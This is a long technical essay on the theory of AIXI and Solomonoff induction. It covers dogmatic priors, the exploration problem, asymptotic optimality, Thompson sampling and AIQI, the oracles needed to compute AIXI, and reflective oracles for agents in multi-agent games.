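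If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the copy has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture (about 99% of the total), the agent expects less than 0.01 from leaving the dogma, even if leaving would bring the highest possible reward under the ordinary mixture. It therefore follows the dogma for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. If the dogma for a prediction task is to get every third bit right and the others wrong, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

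Leike and Hutter estimate that such a machine needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine in this example. Those 7 bits add about 2.4 to Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error, but a difference this small can determine whether AIXI ever tries anything new.

The same trick affects the Legg–Hutter measure. For any given AIXI, one can choose a machine that puts nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores close to 0, while the best policy scores close to 1. With another machine, doing nothing gets almost the highest score. The measure can therefore compare ways of learning only after someone has chosen the machine.

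Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so it is hard to rule these out on the grounds that nobody would choose them. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how long a program each machine needs to imitate the others, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring short interpreters to and from a reference machine only moves the problem to the choice of that reference.

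It wouldn't be right to read these results as proof that AIXI on an everyday machine behaves stupidly, since they are worst cases.

 What they rule out is a guarantee that holds for every choice of machine.

### When AIXI stops exploring

AIXI can also miss higher rewards without a rigged machine. Suppose it has been pulling a left lever that gives a reward of 0.5 every cycle. It has never tried the right lever, and it assigns probability $p$ to that lever always giving 1 and probability $1-p$ to it always giving 0. Each cycle of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%. It is worth trying the right lever once, and going back if it gives nothing, only if $p$ is above about 0.99%.

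If $p$ is 0.5%, AIXI never pulls the right lever, so $p$ stays at 0.5% forever unless AIXI gets other evidence. If the lever does give a reward of 1, AIXI gets half the reward it could have had for the rest of time. Its decision is still correct under its own prior, which gives a 199 in 200 chance that testing the lever would be a waste.

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments, however long it runs. His standard was asymptotic optimality, which is based on the gap at each cycle between the agent's expected future reward and that of the best policy starting from the same history. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this gap to shrink to zero. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average gap over all cycles so far to shrink to zero, so bad stretches may recur if they become rare enough.

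The comparison starts from the agent's current history, so an agent in hell counts as optimal because no agent could do better from there. This avoids the problem of the irreversible first choice, but it is also the standard's main weakness.

Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The levers show roughly why. If the right lever pays nothing, an agent that keeps testing it forever loses reward each time, so the gap never disappears for good. If the agent instead makes its last test in cycle $T$, there is another environment in which the right lever starts paying 1 just after cycle $T$. The agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it never discovers that the lever pays in the second.

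Lattimore's agent BayesExp, from 2013, achieves the weak version by adding periods of deliberate exploration to a Bayesian agent. But Leike and Hutter doubt that we should want this kind of optimality, because BayesExp has to take actions that it expects to be very damaging or dangerous.

### Thompson sampling and AIQI

An agent can also explore by acting partly at random. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts as if that environment were the true one. In Leike's version, it draws again once the remaining cycles account for only a small share of the total discount weight, measured from the last draw. If rewards lose 1% of their value per cycle and the share is set at 1%, the agent draws a new environment every 459 cycles.

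In the lever example, Thompson sampling picks an environment where the right lever is good in one draw out of 200, on average, so it eventually pulls that lever and learns whether it is good. Leike proves that the expected gap between Thompson sampling and the best policy shrinks to zero, even in noisy environments.

If a bad right lever meant hell instead of a single lost reward, AIXI would refuse a gamble with a 0.5% chance of success. Thompson sampling would eventually take the gamble, because it acts only on the environment it has drawn, and it would still count as asymptotically optimal afterwards. Leike shows that the total reward lost grows more slowly than the number of cycles if the environment allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting meets some minor conditions. No agent can guarantee this in environments with traps.

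Leike examines eight notions of optimality and finds that only asymptotic optimality is achievable, independent of the prior and not trivially true of every agent. But it implies very little about data efficiency, because an agent could waste its first trillion cycles and still be asymptotically optimal. A guarantee with a time limit would be more useful, but Leike thinks this is probably impossible for such a large class of environments.

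*A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces an agent called AIQI, which doesn't model its environment. AIQI predicts the reward that will follow each action over a fixed number of cycles. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. For any margin ε, one can set it up so that its gap to the best policy eventually stays within ε. With the same 1% discounting and a margin of 0.1, the theorem allows at most one random action per 10,000 cycles on average.

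The paper also repeats a stronger form of Lattimore and Hutter's result, that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this for margins below 1/4. AIQI can because it never stops exploring. It also eventually comes within ε of the best expected reward under the universal prior, which is AIXI's own standard.

The proof assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that AIQI's predictor must already give some weight to the correct prediction of its own future rewards. Those rewards depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on the predictor. AIQI also isn't always self-optimising. If it learns from a history produced by another policy, it may keep choosing actions that would be good only if that policy took over afterwards. When a self-optimising policy exists, AIXI doesn't have this weakness.

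AIQI shows that an agent can be nearly optimal in the long run without a model of the world. But the theorem puts no limit on how many cycles this takes, so it doesn't show that such an agent learns quickly.

AIXI's advantage is that it is optimal under the universal prior even in the early cycles. But it is the best agent throughout only in this sense, which depends on accepting the prior. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence. Their work helped to undermine Hutter's own claim from 2003, when he wrote that he firmly believed AIXI to be universally optimal.

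### Which results need unlimited computation

Solomonoff's predictor, like AIXI, sums over all programs, but the proof of its bound needs much less. It works for any list of candidate environments that includes the true one. With 1,000 equally weighted candidates, each of them quick to run, an ordinary computer could make the predictions, and the total expected squared error would be at most about 3.5. Unlimited computation is the price of a list that leaves out no computable environment. (Priors that penalise slow programs have loss bounds of their own.)

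AIXI's Bayes optimality needs the full list of environments, and therefore an oracle. Thompson sampling over all computable environments has to draw an environment from beliefs that no algorithm can calculate exactly, then find the best policy for it. The known way to guarantee a grain of truth for AIQI also uses an oracle. Leike describes a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, but it is only limit computable.

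The negative results don't depend on that assumption. More computing power wouldn't help an agent choose between heaven and hell, or help AIXI overcome a dogmatic prior. Pareto optimality takes almost no computation, since a program that always outputs the same action is Pareto optimal.

Computable policies can come as close as you like to AIXI's expected reward under AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table. If rewards lose 1% of their value per cycle, a program that copies AIXI's first 459 actions and then does anything comes within 0.01 of AIXI's expected reward. With two possible percepts per cycle, the table would need more than $10^{138}$ entries. Such a program exists mathematically and would only have to look up each action, but someone would first have to work out what AIXI would do to fill in the table.

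## The oracle AIXI needs and what it supplies

A table of AIXI's first few hundred actions exists as a mathematical object, but no program can produce such tables for every length. A better formula wouldn't help, because a short proof shows that any learner that succeeds in every computable environment is also incomputable.

### A sequence that defeats its own predictor

A predictor that runs on an ordinary computer reads the bits so far and gives the probability that the next bit is a 1. For any such predictor, a second program can produce a sequence by running the predictor at every step and outputting a 0 if that probability is above one half, and a 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the correct bit more than an even chance. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

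Laplace's rule, a classic formula for predicting from past frequencies, is easy to defeat. After $n$ bits, of which $k$ were ones, it gives another 1 the probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. With no data this is 1/2, so the sequence starts with a 1. The probability rises to 2/3, so the next bit is a 0, which brings the probability back to 1/2. The sequence continues 101010 forever, and Laplace's rule never predicts this simple pattern. A predictor that also looked for alternating bits would get this sequence right, but putting that predictor inside the second program would produce a different sequence.

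The second program is the predictor with a few instructions added, so it is only slightly longer, and this makes the argument work against Solomonoff's predictor. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, suppose that the predictor is computable and derive a contradiction. If the second program is 1,000 bits long, each bit of its sequence had a probability of at most 1/2, so the first 1,001 bits together have a probability of at most $2^{-1001}$. But the universal prior gives a 1,000-bit program a weight of $2^{-1000}$, and every beginning of the sequence must have at least that probability. Both bounds can't hold, so no program can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities.

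A sequence that defeats Solomonoff's predictor does exist. No program can generate it, though, so the bound on prediction errors doesn't cover it. (If environments could consult an oracle as well, the trouble would return one level up.)

No program can approach the predictor's probabilities from below, although one can approach the total weight of the programs that fit a history this way. Leike and Hutter show this with a proof they take from the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg. If a program could approach the probabilities from below, it could search through possible continuations of a sequence until it confirmed that, after one of them, the predictor would give a 0 a probability above one half. It would then write down that continuation, followed by a 1, and start searching again. This would produce a computable sequence on which Solomonoff's predictor is badly wrong infinitely often, which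 contradicts the bound on its errors. Any program that approximates these probabilities must therefore be able to lower its estimates as well as raise them.

The version for agents uses rewards. If AIXI were computable, we could build an environment that contains a copy of it. The agent would get a reward of 0 until it did something AIXI would not do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after that. This environment would also be computable, so AIXI would give it some weight, say one in a million.

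AIXI acts like AIXI, so it receives only zero rewards. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the reward it expects (on a scale where 1 is the maximum) eventually drops below one in a million. But the environment is consistent with everything AIXI has observed, so it still has at least its original weight, and in that environment any other action would bring the maximum reward. Some other action must therefore have an expected reward of at least one in a million, and AIXI should take it. This contradicts the assumption that it keeps acting like AIXI. Leike and Hutter's proof works for every universal machine, so choosing a different one doesn't avoid the problem.

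These arguments don't apply to a learner that only has to handle a short list of fast candidates, because the sequence that defeats the resulting predictor isn't on the list. They also don't show which oracle AIXI needs. To determine that, we have to look at what goes wrong when a computer tries to find AIXI's next action.

### What infinite time per action means

Let $h$ be the history before cycle $k$, and let $\xi(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$ be the total weight of all programs that output the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. If AIXI's lifetime ends after cycle $m$, it takes the action $a_k$ that maximises

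$$W(h,a_k) = \sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\;\xi(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

This is the unnormalised value of the action. Dividing it by the total weight of the programs that fit the history would give the expected reward.

A computer can approach $W$ by running all programs side by side, as before, and recalculating the sums and maxima whenever another program completes a sequence of $m$ percepts. If no reward is negative, the result never decreases. Hutter notes that this holds for the unnormalised value and that he will need this property later.

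Negative rewards would break this, because a program that produces its output late could then lower the total. Leike and Hutter allow adding a constant to every reward to make them all nonnegative, but only for environments that are certain to keep producing percepts. If the percepts may stop, the constant may be added in fewer cycles, so the shift can change which action is best.

The two levers from the first section illustrate the wait for $W$. Programs A and B have weights of 1/4 and 1/8, and two cycles remain. The unnormalised value of starting with the left lever is 6 × 3/8, or 2.25, and that of starting with the right lever is 3 × 1/4 + 16 × 1/8, or 2.75. Program C, with a weight of 1/2, has produced nothing so far. If it ever produces its percepts, the left lever's value rises to 5.25 and the right lever's to 4.25.

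The computer confirms that the left lever is worth more than 5 as soon as C produces its percepts. If C never produces them, the claim is false, but the computer keeps showing 2.25, as it would if C were about to produce them. In general, a computer will confirm any true claim of the form "this action is worth more than $q$" after a finite time, but it may never be able to refute a false one. Some false claims are easy to refute, such as a claim that the total reward exceeds its maximum, but AIXI's choice depends on the ones that are not.

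So the computer always has a leading action, which may change. Here, the right lever leads until C produces its output. With infinitely many programs like C, the lead may change many times. If one action is better than all the others, the lead changes only finitely often. The computer then shows that action from some point on, but nothing indicates when that point has been reached.

Every computable rule for how long to wait fails after some histories, even a very cautious rule such as waiting a trillion steps, or $2^{2^k}$ steps in cycle $k$. If a program could work out from any history a waiting time after which the favourite was always a best action, then waiting that long and taking the favourite would be a computable way to implement AIXI, which the diagonal argument rules out. Each rule must in fact fail after infinitely many histories, because a finite number of failures could be corrected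 with a list of exceptions.

For a given history without a tie, some finite number of steps is enough for AIXI to choose the right action. AIXI needs infinite time per action in the sense that no general method can find such a number.

As Leike and Hutter explained in 2015, if the lifetime is fixed at, say, 20 cycles, there are only finitely many histories. AIXI's policy is then a finite table, and some program contains that table. That program's existence doesn't help us find the table. They therefore ask for one program that takes the lifetime as an input and works for all lifetimes, but no such program exists.

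### Choosing an action with 64 questions

A halting oracle removes the need to wait. For any action $a$ and any fraction $q$, there is a program that approximates $W(h,a)$ and stops as soon as the approximation exceeds $q$. The oracle determines whether this program ever stops. The action is worth more than $q$ if it does and at most $q$ if it doesn't. No finite amount of waiting could establish the second case.

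The agent can now check each claim with one question, and it can narrow down a value by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Suppose there are 4 actions, 16 cycles remain, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent wants to come within $\varepsilon = 1/64$ of the best expected total reward. That total lies between 0 and 16, a range that contains $1{,}024 = 2^{10}$ intervals of length 1/64, so ten questions per action would be enough if the agent knew the weight of the history.

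The agent doesn't know this weight, but the weight is another total that a computer can approach from below, so the agent can ask the same kind of question about it. It asks whether the weight is more than $2^{-1}$, then $2^{-2}$, $2^{-4}$, $2^{-8}$ and so on, until the answer is yes. If the shortest program that fits the history has 1,000 bits, the weight is at least $2^{-1000}$, so the agent gets a yes by the 11th question, which asks about $2^{-1024}$. At most 9 more questions find the whole number $n$ for which the weight is more than $2^{-n}$ but at most $2^{1-n}$.

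The agent now knows the weight to within a factor of two, and this costs one extra question per action. An action's unnormalised value is at most 16 times the weight, so it lies between 0 and $32 \times 2^{-n}$. To be accurate to within 1/64 of the weight, the agent needs intervals no longer than $2^{-n}/64$. The ratio of these lengths is 2,048, or $2^{11}$:

| Task | Questions |
|---|---|
| Finding the weight of the history to within a factor of two | at most 20 |
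| Narrowing down the value of one action | 11 |
| Narrowing down the values of all four actions | 44 |
| Total for the choice | at most 64 |

The agent takes the action whose interval starts highest. The best action's interval starts no higher and has the same length, so the chosen action's expected reward is less than 1/64 below the best.

Halving $\varepsilon$ or doubling the horizon adds one question per action. All the difficulty is in answering the questions, which the oracle does in one step each. With two possible percepts per cycle, the tree of possibilities for the 16 cycles has $8^{16}$ end points, or about 280 trillion, and for each of them the program in the question adds up weights from an infinite list of programs.

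The oracle supplies very little information. Its 64 answers carry at most 64 bits, and the choice of one action out of four is only two bits. The agent's history already contains all the data it needs, but no algorithm can always compute those two bits from it.

The limit of 1/64 applies only to the loss from one choice, assuming perfect play afterwards. If the agent chooses the same way in all 16 cycles, its losses can add up to 1/4. To keep the total below 1/64, it should limit the loss from each choice to 1/1,024, which takes 15 questions per action in the first cycle instead of 11.

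A similar step is missing from Leike and Hutter's proof that a halting oracle is enough for an ε-optimal version of AIXI. They estimate the value of each action to within $\varepsilon/2$ and take the highest, which again limits only the loss from a single choice. Their result still holds, because an agent with an infinite horizon can limit its loss to $\varepsilon/2$ in the first cycle, $\varepsilon/4$ in the second, and so on, so that its losses never add up to more than $\varepsilon$. Each cycle then requires one more oracle question per action than the cycle before.

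Exact optimality requires a stronger oracle, one that can determine whether a program *with a halting oracle* will ever stop. With only a halting oracle, the agent can try to show that action $a$ is better than action $b$ by searching for a fraction $q$ between their values, so that the oracle answers yes for $a$ and no for $b$. The search succeeds if $a$ is better, but if the two are exactly equal, it never ends, and the agent is stuck like an ordinary computer waiting for program C.

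### Which oracle each agent needs

Logicians rank such problems by difficulty in the arithmetical hierarchy. A problem's rank depends on how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in its statement.

"This program will stop" means that there is a step at which it stops. A computer can confirm such a statement by running the program, and logicians call this class of statements $\Sigma_1$. The opposite, "this program will never stop", belongs to $\Pi_1$, which a computer can refute but not confirm. "This program will keep writing output forever" belongs to $\Pi_2$. It means that for every number $n$ there is a step by which the program has written $n$ symbols, and running the program can neither confirm nor refute this.

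Each level has its own oracle. A halting oracle answers everything in $\Sigma_1$ and $\Pi_1$, and whatever an agent can compute with its help is limit computable. A second-level oracle, the stronger kind that handles ties, does the same for $\Sigma_2$ and $\Pi_2$, and so on upwards. Leike and Hutter place AIXI and related agents in this hierarchy. The table gives an oracle that is strong enough in each case, for an infinite horizon with discounted rewards:

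| Agent | To act optimally | To act ε-optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | halting oracle | none |
| Knows its environment, which is only lower semicomputable | second-level oracle | halting oracle |
| AIXI, if every reward received counts | second-level oracle | halting oracle |
| AIXI, if only rewards in endless histories count | third-level oracle | second-level oracle |

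The agent in the first row can need an oracle even though its environment is known and computable. Expectimax finishes if the horizon is finite and the probabilities are exact fractions. But with an infinite horizon, or with probabilities that a program can only calculate more and more precisely, two values can look equal at every precision tried so far and still be different.

Take Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an agent must choose permanently between two levers. The right lever gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. The left lever does the same, but if the cycle number ever reaches a counterexample to the conjecture, it gives nothing from then on. If the agent must choose the left lever in a tie, it will choose left if the conjecture is true and right if it is false, so it has to settle the conjecture to act exactly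 as its definition requires.

An ε-optimal agent can take either lever without settling the conjecture. Computers have checked the conjecture up to about four billion billion, so any counterexample lies beyond that. If rewards lose 1% of their value per cycle, anything that happens that late is worth practically nothing.

Leike and Hutter use a similar device to prove that some known lower semicomputable environments are $\Pi_2$-hard, which means that an agent that acted optimally in them would answer every $\Pi_2$ question. The environment encodes the number of a question in its observations. One action then gives a reward of 1 forever, while the other is equally good only if the answer to the question is yes. The agent must take the second action in a tie, so its choice reveals the answer. However, this hardness comes entirely from the tie rule. The first action is never worse, so an agent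 that always took it would also be optimal and wouldn't have to answer anything. Ties are a problem only if no action is known to be at least as good as the others.

On at least some universal machines, AIXI needs an oracle even to choose between actions that aren't tied in value. Leike and Hutter construct such a machine, which gives 80% of the weight to an altered world and 20% to an ordinary universal mixture. The altered world behaves like the ordinary mixture until the observations encode a program's number. The agent then has two actions, the first of which gives a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle. The second gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle if the program eventually stops, and otherwise the agent never receives another percept.

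If the program stops, the second action is better by 1/2 in the altered world, which gives it a lead of 0.4 after weighting. The ordinary mixture can reduce this lead by at most 0.2. If the program never stops, the first action has the same lead, with the same possible reduction. The better action is therefore always ahead by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an agent that must be within 1/9 of optimal has to choose it. Anyone who could calculate such an agent's actions could tell which programs stop. For this machine, a halting oracle is both sufficient and necessary.

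This is compatible with the lookup table that comes within 0.01 of AIXI's expected reward. The table comes that close only when expected reward is measured from the start, and it covers finitely many histories. Leike and Hutter require the agent to stay within $\varepsilon$ after every history, however long or unlikely.

The paper leaves open whether the same lower bound holds on every machine. For an arbitrary machine it proves only that AIXI isn't computable, so AIXI always needs something no computer can supply. A halting oracle is always enough for the ε-optimal version if every reward counts, and on some machines nothing weaker is enough.

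Agents that explore more than AIXI need oracles of about the same strength. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents ignore rewards and try to gain as much information as possible. With a finite horizon, their optimal versions need at most a second-level oracle, and their ε-optimal versions at most a halting oracle. BayesExp, which switches between seeking information and seeking reward, also needs at most a second-level oracle. Leike and Hutter reduce this requirement to a halting oracle by replacing BayesExp's exact choices with approximate ones whose errors shrink as the cycles pass, and the resulting agent is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

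### Approximable or not?

The abstract of Leike and Hutter's paper states that AIXI "is not limit computable, thus it cannot be approximated using finite computation". Hutter had earlier seemed to say the opposite, calling AIXI's action "approximable or computable in the limit" in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He repeated in 2003 that an algorithm's outputs would eventually converge to the exact action, though "we can never be sure whether we have already reached it".

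The two statements are about different versions of AIXI. Hutter's version has a finite horizon, and his algorithm is the one whose output can change as it runs. It converges if one action is strictly best. If two actions tie, their running totals may approach the same number while the larger of the two keeps changing, so the output may never settle. Elsewhere in the 2003 paper, Hutter suggests picking the alphabetically first of several equally good policies. This makes the definition precise, but it doesn't help the algorithm, which can't detect a tie.

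Leike and Hutter's negative result mainly concerns an infinite horizon combined with a definition of value from Hutter's 2005 book. That definition takes a horizon of $m$ cycles, counts reward only in histories that last for all $m$ cycles, and then lets $m$ grow without limit. In the limit, it counts only rewards in histories that never end. This matters because AIXI's environments include programs that produce a few percepts and then no more.

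Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives 0.01, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent that wants the most reward should take the first action. Under the 2005 definition, however, that action has a value of zero because the environment ends after it, so the agent takes the second.

The definition also makes the value harder to compute. If every reward received counts, a longer horizon can only add reward, so the approximation rises with more computing and a longer horizon. If only rewards in endless histories count, a longer horizon can also remove reward, as with the action that gives reward 1 and ends the environment. Deciding whether a reward counts then requires knowing whether the environment will ever stop producing percepts, which is a $\Pi_2$ question. Solomonoff's predictor likewise moves up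 a level in the arithmetical hierarchy, at least on some universal machines, if its prior excludes all programs that eventually stop producing output.

On a suitably chosen machine, even an ε-optimal agent with the 2005 definition and an infinite horizon has to answer $\Pi_2$ questions, so it isn't limit computable. This is the only version of AIXI for which Leike and Hutter's theorems establish the claim in their abstract. Leike and Hutter recommend a definition that counts every reward received. Under that definition, an ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable on every machine, even with an infinite horizon, and ε can shrink towards zero as the cycles pass.

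Their results show that a second-level oracle is enough for the exactly optimal agent with the recommended definition, but they don't show that AIXI itself, as opposed to an agent in some specially built known environment, ever needs one. Whether it does depends largely on how often AIXI faces a tie. If it faced only finitely many, a finite list of exceptions would handle them. For the 2005 definition, Leike and Hutter list as open problems whether some machine produces infinitely many ties, and whether some machine produces only finitely many.

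So Hutter was right about the version he described, except when there are ties, and ties don't reduce the agent's expected reward. The negative result is a good reason to drop the 2005 definition, but not to think that AIXI in general can't be approximated.

### What is the use of a standard nobody can compute?

In their 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be limit computable, because otherwise the model "would be useless to guide practical research". They repeat this requirement in their 2017 paper. The ε-optimal AIXI that counts every reward meets it, but the one that counts only rewards in endless histories does not.

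Limit computability is a very lenient test, though, because it requires only that some program converge eventually. A program that outputs "left" for its first $10^{100}$ steps and only then starts approximating AIXI would pass. Hutter concedes that the approximation converges too slowly to have direct practical use, so the guarantee is little help to someone building an agent that must act within a limited time.

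Hutter defends AIXI as a definition of the problem that AI research is trying to solve, and a definition can be correct even if nobody can calculate what it defines. AIXI is also an upper limit, since no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. The Carnot efficiency is a similar limit for heat engines. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half of its heat into work, so an engineer whose engine converts 40% knows how much it could still improve.

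But calculating the Carnot efficiency takes one division, whereas a computer can in general confirm only lower bounds on AIXI's expected reward. No general method could certify that an agent is within 1% of AIXI, because that would require an upper bound. AIXI is therefore much less useful for measuring agents than the comparison suggests, though it does show which failures, such as the wrong choice between heaven and hell, no faster computer could prevent.

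Leike and Hutter also credit AIXI with inspiring some impressive applications, citing a program that Joel Veness and colleagues described in 2011. That program replaces the list of all environments with a much simpler family of models, and expectimax with random sampling of possible futures. AIXI's definition gave Veness and his colleagues a target to approximate, but it doesn't specify which models to keep or how long to sample before acting, because neither choice matters with an oracle.

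Hutter found a use for the slow approximation from below. We can sometimes prove that a program's next action is worth at least a certain amount, even though nobody can prove that AIXI's action is worth no more than that. His computable agent, AIXItl, chooses among programs that come with such proofs.

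## What happens when the oracle is also part of the world

An oracle makes AIXI stronger than anything in the environments it considers. The universal prior covers only computable environments, and AIXI isn't computable, so none of them contains another AIXI. If two AIXIs play each other, each faces an opponent that, in general, no program in its prior can reproduce, so the guarantee that AIXI learns to predict its percepts no longer applies.

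*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2015), by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this a "pretty fundamental flaw" because real environments contain agents as powerful as each other. As a remedy, it proposes a different kind of oracle, which agents and environments can share.

### A halting oracle for everyone

Letting environment programs call the halting oracle too does not solve the problem, because the diagonal argument applies again one level up. If a computer with a halting oracle could run a predictor for this larger class of environments, a second program with the same oracle could always output the bit to which the predictor assigned the lower probability, and this program would also belong to the class.

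The predictor therefore needs something stronger, such as a second-level oracle. No environment in the class has one, so the predictor is again more powerful than everything it can predict. If the environments are given second-level oracles, the predictor needs a third-level oracle, and so on.

A single halting oracle also cannot correctly answer every question about programs that call it. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will ever stop, then run forever if the answer is yes and stop if the answer is no, so either answer would be false.

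Fallenstein and colleagues consider a weaker oracle, which returns whether a program outputs 0 or 1 and may return either answer if the program never outputs anything. This oracle still fails on a program that queries it about the program's own output and then outputs the opposite. The program always stops, so the oracle must answer correctly, but the program makes either answer wrong.

The same difficulty arises in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each has the other's source code. If each runs the other to predict its move, neither ever finishes. They also can't both predict correctly, because the first would then match the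 second's coin while the second would show the opposite of the first's. In game theory, the players avoid this problem by tossing their coins, and the new oracle uses randomness in a similar way.

### How a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and call the same oracle. A query has three parts: a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$. It asks whether $T$, given $x$, outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The oracle $O$ always answers 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and its answers must satisfy two conditions:

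$$\Pr[T(x)=1] > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$\Pr[T(x)=0] > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

If neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or make a fresh random choice each time. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, this happens only if $p$ is exactly the probability that it outputs 1.

The oracle's answers are less constrained when a program sometimes runs forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and never stops in the remaining cases. The oracle must answer yes for $p$ below 0.3 and no for $p$ above 0.5, but in between it may give either answer or randomise. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the oracle must answer yes below a single cutoff in that range and no above it, and may randomise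 only at the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.4, the oracle treats the program as one that outputs 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6.

This freedom means that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. Suppose we query it about a program that runs program C from the lever example and outputs 1 as soon as C produces a percept. If C does produce one, the oracle must answer yes. If C never does, the oracle may still answer yes, so a yes doesn't show whether C produces a percept. An agent with a reflective oracle never learns whether C is stuck. The oracle supplies percepts for C either way, and the agent discards C when those percepts disagree with what it observes.

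### A program that does the opposite

Let $T$ be a program that asks the oracle whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let $a$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-a$.

- If $a$ is less than 1/2, $T$ outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle must then always say yes, so $a$ would have to be 1.
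- If $a$ is greater than 1/2, $T$ outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle must then always say no, so $a$ would have to be 0.
- If $a$ is exactly 1/2, $T$ outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may then answer as it likes, including at random with even odds.

Only the last case is consistent. The oracle tosses a fair coin, and $T$ can't make it wrong, because neither answer is false when the probability that $T$ outputs 1 is exactly 1/2. If $T$ queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.7 instead, the same reasoning gives $a = 0.3$, and $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.7.

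### Why consistent answers exist

The oracle has to be consistent about all programs at once, including programs that query it about each other. The existence proof in *Reflective Oracles* starts with an arbitrary guess at the probability that the oracle answers yes to each query. This guess determines how every program behaves, and that behaviour determines which answers the two conditions allow. The guess is a reflective oracle if its own probabilities are among the allowed answers, which makes it what mathematicians call a fixed point.

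For the program that does the opposite, we can draw this as a graph, with the guess $a$ on the horizontal axis and the allowed answers on the vertical axis. The graph has height 1 to the left of 1/2 and height 0 to the right. At exactly 1/2, every height from 0 to 1 is allowed, so a vertical line joins the two pieces. A fixed point is where the graph meets the diagonal, which here happens on the vertical line. If the oracle couldn't randomise, that line would be missing and the graph would jump over the diagonal, leaving no fixed point.

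Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this picture to many dimensions, and a later generalisation covers infinitely many, one for each query. The theorem requires that the allowed answers always form a set without gaps and that the graph include its boundary. Letting the oracle randomise at the threshold ensures that both conditions hold. John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that games have equilibria, situations in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

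Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents who use a reflective oracle to pick their best actions always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. Matching pennies has only one Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

Some games have several consistent outcomes. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must swerve left or right. They pass safely if both choose left or both choose right. There are three consistent outcomes: both go left, both go right, or each tosses a coin, in which case they crash half the time. Which one they follow depends on the reflective oracle. If each driver had a different reflective oracle, one might go left and the other right, even though both oracles were consistent. The theory assumes that everyone shares the same oracle.

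### Choosing an action with one question

An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whose values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may say anything, but then both actions are optimal. Ties, which defeated the halting oracle, do no harm here.

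With four actions, the agent compares the first two, then the winner with the third, and then that winner with the fourth. Three questions give an exactly optimal choice, where the agent with a halting oracle needed up to 64 for an approximate one. (The programs in these questions call the oracle many more times, but the agent never has to run them.)

### Agents that learn about each other

So far, the players have known each other's programs. Usually, an agent has to learn what the others are like while they learn about it. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever and choose the best strategy given their beliefs. They showed that if each player gives some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. They called this probability a grain of truth.

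It is hard to guarantee that each player's beliefs give some probability to the other's actual strategy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs can include the strategy the other actually uses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that this no longer holds if the players also consider "tit for tat" possible, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, because the best reply may then be a strategy that neither player considered possible.

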